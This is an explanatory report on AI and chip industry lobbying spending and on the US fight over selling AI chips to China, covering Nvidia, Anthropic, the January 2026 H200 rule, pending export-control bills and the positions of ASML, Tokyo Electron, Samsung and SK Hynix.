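The $7.5 million figure is probably too high. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports for that quarter total only $4.42 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. POGO may have added reports from the outside firms that these companies hire. Under official guidance, a company with its own lobbyists should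 include those firms' fees in its total, so adding them again would count the same money twice. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (24 Orë, 2026), an Albanian news report, gives nearly $6 million for the same companies in the third quarter.

The method can make a large difference to a single company's total. Legis1, which tracks lobbying reports, put Anthropic's total since 2023 at $4.94 million by adding $1.02 million from outside firms to $3.92 million from the company's own reports. If the company's reports already included the outside fees, that total is about a quarter too high. POGO's growth rates are more reliable than its totals if it used the same method for every quarter.

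Anthropic's own lobbying spending was higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's fell slightly between the first and second quarters, to about a fifth of Meta's, even though export controls affect Nvidia's sales much more directly than Meta's. Meta's total also includes lobbying on privacy, online safety, content moderation and digital taxes.

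Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the first half of 2025. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, raised its first figure by $740,000 after TikTok's American joint venture filed a late report. Companies sometimes correct their own figures too. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data service, lists Nvidia's spending for the last quarter of 2025 as both $1.44 million and $1.46 million, probably because Nvidia amended its report.

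Another way to measure AI lobbying is to count what lobbying firms earn. They received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The total includes clients from any industry but leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. Because a firm reports one income figure for each client, an analyst has to either include fees for other work or estimate the share for AI.

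### Brussels

The European Union has a transparency register in which companies and associations declare what they spend on lobbying its institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, analysed the digital industry's entries in October 2025. They found 733 companies and associations that together spent €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023, and employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. Meta spent the most, about €10 million, less than half of what it spends in Washington in a year.

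The €151 million covers lobbying on privacy, competition and the rules for online platforms as well as AI. It leaves out carmakers, banks and other companies outside the digital industry that lobby on AI. Organisations declare their spending once a year, as a range, so small changes may not appear.

The EU's records give more detail about lobbying meetings than American ones do. The European Commission publishes the dates and subjects of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so a researcher can count the ones about AI. An American lobbying report lists the agencies a company contacted, but not the officials, the dates or the number of meetings.

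### How to read a lobbying report

The report that Nvidia (2026) filed for January to March 2026 gives total spending of $1.29 million, with no breakdown by subject. The rest of the report is divided into five subject areas: trade, energy, labour and antitrust, the computer industry, and defence.

The trade section is the most informative because it is the only one that names bills. In it, Nvidia lists the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China; and the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. Nvidia also lists the NDAA and changes to the export regulations. It describes its subjects in the other four sections only in general terms, such as "semiconductor design & fabrication".

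Each section also lists the parts of government that Nvidia contacted. The Treasury appears only under trade, so Nvidia probably spoke to it about chip exports or something closely related. The Treasury later helped to write the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, though the report doesn't show whether Nvidia discussed the idea with the Treasury.

The records also list the lobbyists' earlier government jobs. One of Nvidia's lobbyists had worked for the US Trade Representative and the White House, and another had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman. All five lobbyists appear in all five sections, so a reader can't tell who worked mainly on trade.

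Nvidia doesn't state its position on any of the bills, and the law doesn't require it to. Anthropic's (2026) report for the same quarter also names the AI OVERWATCH Act without stating a position. Readers have to look elsewhere for the two companies' views. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) treated the defeat of the GAIN AI Act as a victory for Nvidia. Anthropic supports targeted export controls on AI chips, according to Crypto News Australia's *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*. Such controls also make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to get computing power.

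POGO's $7.5 million therefore includes money from companies that want opposite export policies. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. The spending figures can't show which description is more accurate.

Comparing a company's reports over time can show when it started lobbying on a subject. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June adds the Chip Security Act, another export-control bill called the MATCH Act, and several bills on military AI. It also adds the Commerce Department and the Treasury to the agencies lobbied. But Anthropic repeats much the same long list of subjects under computing, science and defence, and names both departments each time, so a reader can't tell which subjects it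 raised with the Treasury. Nvidia's shorter lists make it possible to match subjects to agencies.

### What the reports leave out

Even the spending totals are only roughly comparable. Filers report a "good faith estimate", rounded to the nearest $10,000, using one of three accounting methods. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic used the lobbying law's definition of lobbying, while Nvidia used one from the tax code. Unlike the lobbying law, the tax definition includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public, but it covers fewer executive branch officials. Anthropic reported more spending than Nvidia in each of the first two quarters, but the different definitions could account for part of the gap.

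Trade associations make it harder to trace lobbying money to individual companies. SEMI, the chip industry association, reported spending of $470,000 in July 2026 as a single total, so its report doesn't show whether toolmakers or chip manufacturers paid for most of it (SEMI, 2026). The law sometimes requires an association to name a member that helps run its lobbying, but not to disclose how much that member paid.

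Rivals can also belong to the same association. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta have all been members of the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. The coalition's lobbying reports may show the industry's shared interest in building data centres, but the members disagree about chip exports and safety law.

Some attempts to influence policy never appear in lobbying reports. Tanglis and O'Grady point to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, and to PJM, which runs the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states. Data-centre companies take part in technical discussions there about who gets connected to the grid and who pays. Richard Glick, a former chairman of the commission, has a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition at PJM. Such work could matter more to a data-centre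 company than a meeting in Congress.

The law also leaves out many contacts by chief executives, because a person generally counts as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz sat on a White House advisory council on AI. Their advice to the administration doesn't add to their companies' lobbyist counts. The spending totals also exclude donations to candidates and super PACs, which are reported separately under election law.

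## Who in American business wants AI chips sold to China, and who wants them withheld?

Nvidia, AMD and their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, want the government to allow AI chip sales to China. Anthropic wants the government to block them. Microsoft and Amazon supported a 2025 proposal to let American buyers purchase scarce chips first. These positions mostly reflect whether a company sells or buys chips, but some of the biggest buyers took no side. The companies also disagree about how export controls affect China.

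### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's best products, so Nvidia designed the H800, which was as fast at arithmetic as its H100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the government extended the rule to the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, so it was still useful for running AI models.

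The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended export licensing for AI chips to most of the world. It put 18 close allies under light rules, kept a near-ban on China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and limited how many chips the remaining countries could buy. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed the rule out without consulting the industry. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for some of its limits to be tighter. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

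Policy on the H20 changed three times in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia's sales of the chip were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

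On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 chip, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The January 2026 rule carried out that decision, according to a legal analysis published by JD Supra.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

Under the rule, chips below limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance get case-by-case review instead of being refused by default. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its memory. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The other scores in the table come from the same calculation, using the makers' published speeds.

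| | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Limit for case-by-case review** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The processing limit is less than 1 per cent above the score of AMD's chip, which suggests that officials chose which products to allow before they set the numbers. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one for China to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

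The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year. It kept its default of refusing licences for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company can apply for H200s on better terms in Shanghai than in Singapore.

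A chip's route to China determines whether its importer owes the fee. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but the bureau still refuses direct shipments from abroad to China by default. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must enter the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples before export. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the importer owes a 25 per cent tariff on entry for listed chips that are not intended for use in the United States. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says chips for American data centres are exempt.

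The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that they can't reclaim this 25% tariff.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 300,000 H200s to customers for use in the United States. The rule caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its American shipments, so Nvidia could send up to 150,000 there. Suppose also that each chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, and that the tariff applies to the full sale price.

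| Per chip | Sold in the United States | Sold to China, same price | Sold to China, higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tariff | $0 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| Production cost | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Left for Nvidia | $22,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |

Selling the full 150,000 chips at $30,000 each would bring in $4.5 billion, of which the government would collect $1.125 billion and Nvidia would keep $2.25 billion after production costs. The Chinese sales would still be very profitable, but Nvidia would need to charge a third more to earn as much per chip as it does at home. If an American customer wanted the same chips, Nvidia would have to certify that the exports would not delay that order. The cap would rise by one chip for every two more H200s sold in the United States, so it would rise slowly once American buyers had moved on to newer models.

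Nvidia sold far fewer chips than the rule allowed. When the bureau posted the rule, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s it had licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the product in the first half of its financial year.

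### The sellers

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026 but earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue that quarter. But in May 2025 Huang valued China's AI chip market at $50 billion, more than a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its late 2026 rate. Nvidia would have to share that market with Chinese rivals and AMD.

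Chips are so scarce that a ban on sales to China costs Nvidia little for now, so its lobbying makes more sense as an effort to protect its future business. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's software, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. If Chinese developers learn to use Huawei's chips and software instead, Nvidia could lose them permanently and later have to compete with Huawei in other countries.

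Huang argues that selling AI chips to China serves the national interest. In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market to expand in. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a similar argument for the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

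AMD has less to lose than Nvidia in dollars but more in proportion to its size. It expected the April 2025 licence requirement to cost it about $1.5 billion in sales that year, when its total revenue was almost $35 billion. AMD also has fewer customers committed to its software, and China is one of the places where it could win some from Nvidia. Both companies still want a rule that allows sales to China, because neither can compete for customers there without one.

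The Semiconductor Industry Association represents many companies that make no AI chips. Their main risk is probably that the dispute spreads to the ordinary chips they sell to Chinese makers of phones, cars and appliances. In 2023 the association asked the US government to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted more widely and studied their effects.

Nvidia has influence within the association. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, is a longtime board member who helped direct the association's lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. CBS put the cost of the effort to preserve sales to China at nearly $10.5 million. Lobbying reports don't divide spending by subject, so any figure for a single campaign is hard to check. CBS's sources also said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce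 Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such access could matter more than the amount spent.

### The case for withholding chips

Anthropic is the most prominent AI company that wants AI chips withheld from China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 policy statement that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". He argues that American chips would speed up China's AI development. Anthropic also wants stronger action against smuggling.

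Anthropic has commercial reasons to support strict export rules. Chinese developers, which offer capable models at low prices, would compete better with more computing power. Anthropic also rents a great deal of computing power, so it benefits if more chips stay in the United States. It sells no chips and doesn't offer its models in China, so a strict rule costs it almost nothing directly.

Some of Anthropic's choices are harder to explain by short-term profit. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. It has also continued to disagree publicly with Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These choices suggest Anthropic means what it says about security, though cutting off Chinese-owned customers could also serve its business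 by making it harder for rivals to learn from its models.

Advocacy groups that neither buy nor sell chips make much the same case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that while supply is short, every advanced chip sold to China is one that an American company can't use. In Yandle's terms, such groups are Baptists, who support a restriction on moral grounds, while Anthropic is partly a bootlegger because it also stands to profit from the restriction.

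### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. To get a licence to sell to China or another country under an arms embargo, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not giving the foreign buyer a better price. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill.

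Microsoft publicly endorsed the act, and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Anthropic also backed it, that Google and Meta had taken no position, and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the act.

The act offered hyperscalers an earlier place in the queue for chips. A later version would also have let trusted American companies ship chips to their own data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. This made the act very different from the AI Diffusion Rule, which Microsoft had criticised for limiting where American companies could build.

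Dependence on Nvidia only partly explains these positions. Google designs its own AI chips and rents them to others, so it had less reason to care about its place in Nvidia's queue. But Amazon also designs its own chips and reportedly supported the act, while Meta, which relied heavily on Nvidia, stayed out. Meta may not have wanted to annoy its main supplier, which decides how to share out scarce chips, or a White House that opposed the act. That risk probably kept some buyers who would have welcomed the priority from supporting the act publicly.

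Nvidia compared the act to the cancelled Diffusion Rule and argued that it would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company's foreign sales took nothing away from American customers. But if that was true, Nvidia could easily have made the certification. The act would have hurt Nvidia most if American customers were waiting for chips, or if officials and customers could dispute what counted as a backlog.

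The January 2026 rule adopted a version of the priority for American buyers. The bureau wrote the rule without a vote in Congress and can change it the same way, but if the act had put the priority into law, a later administration would have needed Congress to remove it.

At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. Nvidia's in-house lobbying reports alone can't support that figure for one bill, because at the rate it reported for the last quarter of 2025, $5 million would be most of a year's federal lobbying on all subjects. Banks also accused Huang of now claiming to support the bill. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

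### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said that export restrictions strengthened Chinese competitors. The restrictions may have done this by pushing Chinese AI companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can spend the revenue on research and factories. Those customers also find faults in the chips and write software for them, which helps the suppliers improve the next chip.

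But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 export controls. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a formal goal in 2015. In the summer of 2022, its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, was already making chips with 7-nanometre technology, which Huawei later used in its phones and AI chips. Some of China's progress since October 2022 would have happened without the controls, but nobody can observe how much.

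When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, Chinese officials limited purchases. Beijing was evidently willing to protect Huawei and its other chipmakers even without American restrictions, which weakens Huang's argument that licences would keep China dependent on American technology. Huang could reply that three years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but then the damage would be hard to undo by selling chips now.

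Supply also limits Chinese chipmaking. A company such as Huawei needs advanced manufacturing equipment and fast memory, which other export controls restrict. If it already sells every chip it can make, an extra order raises its prices and its incentive to invest but doesn't increase its output that year. So controls on chips alone are likely to help Chinese chipmakers more than controls on chips and equipment together. This is a reason to judge the two kinds of control together, as Amodei does when he opposes selling China either chips or equipment.

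The best-supported version of Huang's claim is that export controls led China to put more effort into its own chips. There is much weaker evidence that those chips will match Nvidia's sooner as a result.

### Do chip sales reduce the American lead in computing power?

Selling chips to China adds to its computing power unless the chips replace others it would have got anyway. The 150,000 H200s in the example have the processing performance of about a million H20s, or about 66,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By that estimate, the H200s would provide nearly as much processing performance as all the AI chips Huawei could make in 2025, though Huawei planned to make far more in 2026.

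The effect on the American lead also depends on whether American companies would have received those chips. The H200 uses a similar TSMC manufacturing process to Blackwell chips and the same type of fast memory, so making more H200s for China can mean making fewer chips for Americans, even if no American wants an H200. The January rule addresses this by requiring exporters to certify that they won't divert factory capacity from American users. That promise is hard to check because nobody can observe what TSMC would have made otherwise. The certification in the rule's summary covers chip factories but doesn't mention memory.

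If sales of a chip reached the cap, China would get a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip. China's share of total computing power would be much smaller, because Americans would also have newer chips that China couldn't buy. The claim that sales erode the American lead is therefore sound as a prediction about large sales, but licensed H200 sales through July 2026 were too low to test it or to change the balance much.

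Chinese developers can also get computing power outside licensed sales, by renting American chips in other countries or using chips smuggled into China. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of remote use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People who smuggle or rent these chips evidently don't regard Chinese ones as full substitutes, which supports the view that controls still hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money. But smuggling and rental also reduce what a ban on direct sales can achieve.

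Both sides' claims could be true over different periods. Controls could keep China short of computing power for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry later. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive, as Amodei does, has reason to accept that trade-off, while someone who expects a long commercial rivalry has more reason to worry about Huawei. Each company's view of the timing suits its business, so neither company is a neutral guide to which period matters more.

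### The three bills in the 2026 defence bill

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks had secured a place for that act in the Senate's version. Companies often stop a standalone bill in committee without much notice, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so opponents had to get the measures removed or softened.

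The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, and it includes language aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security already refuses licences for Blackwell chips by default, so the ban would not end any existing Nvidia sales. It would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales in the way that Trump allowed sales of the H200. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a weaker version of Blackwell.

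The 30-day review would restrain a president less if Congress needs a joint resolution to block a licence, as it does to stop an arms sale. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The review would still slow sales and make them more public.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them, according to Faisal. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and mainly concerns foreign toolmakers such as ASML.

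Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The account comes from a small AI news site, but it fits what both companies stood to lose. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Later that month White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on the export measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. That is a change from 2025, when the White House backed Nvidia's effort to get rid of the GAIN AI Act, though officials can also use feedback to weaken a measure.

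### The inquiries into Nvidia

Nvidia's critics gained a more prominent argument when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Huang returned after 11 days. The controversy concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang has said he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and never gave her confidential information.

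The important question for export policy is whether customers such as Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, and what Nvidia knew. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining possible diversion and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies. EconoTimes reported that, as of 2 December, the congressional inquiry had not established that any chips were diverted.

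The next day Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, Huang said, inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some of its equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading the public when he said earlier that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that his statement was not a lie and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

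Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to install Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate its chips. The requirement covers neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. In 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against building tracking features and remote off-switches into chips. Its new programme covers more than 100,000 processors, a small part of the millions it has sold. The programme resembles what the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia may hope to persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary, or to ensure that its existing system would satisfy any law that passes.

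The inquiries also showed how close Nvidia was to the administration. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't testify voluntarily on 17 December.

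Scott supported the chip bills for the first time on the morning of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. His committee is responsible for export controls, and Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The timing fits Culpepper's argument that companies lose influence when an issue becomes prominent. Nvidia had defeated a milder proposal a year earlier, when few voters were following the subject. But the bills had support from both parties and had been in the defence package since July, before Huang's resignation. The scandal therefore doesn't explain why they were included, though it may have made them harder to remove.

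House and Senate leaders had also agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill, and Bloomberg expected them to release the text within days. As of 5 December 2026 the measures were not law. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump, who had approved the H200 sales and publicly supported Huang, still had to sign it.

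## How do chip and AI firms outside the United States line up on export controls?

As in the United States, a foreign company's view of export controls depends largely on what it sells and to whom. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers want to keep selling to Chinese factories, and South Korean memory makers want to keep equipping their own factories in China. Chinese AI chipmakers gain when foreign chips leave the market, while Chinese companies that use AI chips want the best ones they can buy. Nationality also matters, because when a company loses business in China under one country's rules, a foreign rival that makes the same product can benefit.

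### ASML

ASML has never shipped its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. It sells Chinese customers older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several passes. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026.

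The main threat to that business is the MATCH Act, one of the export-control bills in the American defence package. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to align their rules on chipmaking tools with American ones. If they refused, the United States would enforce its own rules through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The act would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

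For Chinese chipmakers, the servicing ban would probably hurt sooner than a ban on new machines. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML would also find it hard to replace the servicing business. While demand is high, it can offer some unsold machines to other customers, but it can't move a service contract for a machine in Wuhan elsewhere.

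JPMorgan's analysts think the act could leave ASML's revenue about 10 per cent below their projection (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, put the loss at 14 to 15 per cent. IO+ describes Dassen's figure as the cost of a servicing ban alone, but a loss that size would be most of ASML's Chinese business, so the figure probably includes lost sales of new machines.

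In public, ASML argues that the act would backfire. Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that it would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The Dutch government shares that fear and has formally rejected the bill. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against it and told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The government wants to keep deciding on licences case by case.

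But the Netherlands has also restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. It has withheld permission to export extreme-ultraviolet machines there since 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV machines. The government objects to the MATCH Act partly over who decides Dutch export policy. ASML benefits from that objection, but the government would have reason to raise it even if the company did not lobby.

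### Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron makes machines that deposit thin layers of material on silicon wafers and etch patterns into them. China's share of its sales fell from a peak of 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to 齐 (2026) in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, which draws on Nikkei Asia. Sales to China by Tokyo Electron and four other large Japanese toolmakers fell by 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, as Wang (2026) also reports in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*.

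Tokyo Electron has been quieter than ASML about export controls, possibly because it has plenty of other customers. There is little public evidence of what it has asked the Japanese government to do. In October 2026 it forecast that AI demand would raise its annual operating profit by 87 per cent, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026).

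Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The rules don't name China, which let the government say that it wasn't targeting any country. When the United States pressed Japan for tighter controls in 2024, Toyota privately warned Japanese officials that China might respond by cutting off minerals that Japanese carmakers need, Bloomberg reported. Toyota sells no chipmaking tools, but this risk gave it a reason to side with the toolmakers against new restrictions.

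In December 2024 the United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new rule that applied American controls to foreign-made tools, because both countries had their own controls. The MATCH Act would replace that exemption with a deadline. Japan also has to consider China's response. In September 2026, during a wider dispute with Japan, China restricted imports of a Japanese chemical used in chipmaking, and Tokyo protested, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

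### Samsung and SK Hynix

In 2024 China accounted for roughly 30 per cent of sales at Samsung's Korean parent company and roughly a quarter at SK Hynix. Their Chinese factories, which depend on American tools, expose them even more directly to American rules. Samsung makes NAND flash, which stores data without power, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, the faster memory that computers use while they work, in Wuxi.

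In 2023 the United States gave both companies open-ended permission to bring American tools into these factories. In August 2025 the Trump administration said it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. South Korea's trade ministry said it had been talking to the US Commerce Department about possible changes and would try to limit the damage (The Korea Times, 2025). Washington then granted annual licences for 2026, but these limit quantities and exclude tools for upgrading or expanding the factories (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

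South Korea was much less confrontational than the Netherlands. It was negotiating tariffs with Washington at the same time, and it relies on American troops for its defence. The annual licences met the most urgent request, which was to keep the factories running, but the companies also wanted to modernise them.

SK Hynix tried to win more licences for Dalian by offering to invest in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York State. SK Hynix said that higher output in Dalian would help pay for them, and that it only wanted to install tools in an empty cleanroom there, not build a new factory. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to 凤凰网's *美国对华限制反伤450亿美元本土投资，SK海力士纽约建厂计划遇阻* (2026). The officials seemed eager for the New York factories but didn't issue the licences.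 The company also needed a waiver from the Treasury, which said it would wait for Commerce's decision.

Solidigm gave up the New York site in December 2026. American officials had risked losing the investment in order to keep chipmaking tools out of China. The offer to invest may have been weaker than it looked, because a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that the administration is meanwhile threatening tariffs on chipmakers that don't build in the United States.

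The MATCH Act could both hurt and help Samsung and SK Hynix. According to *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (Nam, 2026), the draft exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned factories in China but doesn't make clear whether the exemption covers repairs and software updates. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) points out that the act could also slow down CXMT and YMTC, which compete with the two Korean companies on price. The best result for the Korean companies would be a strict law with a broad exemption for their factories in China.

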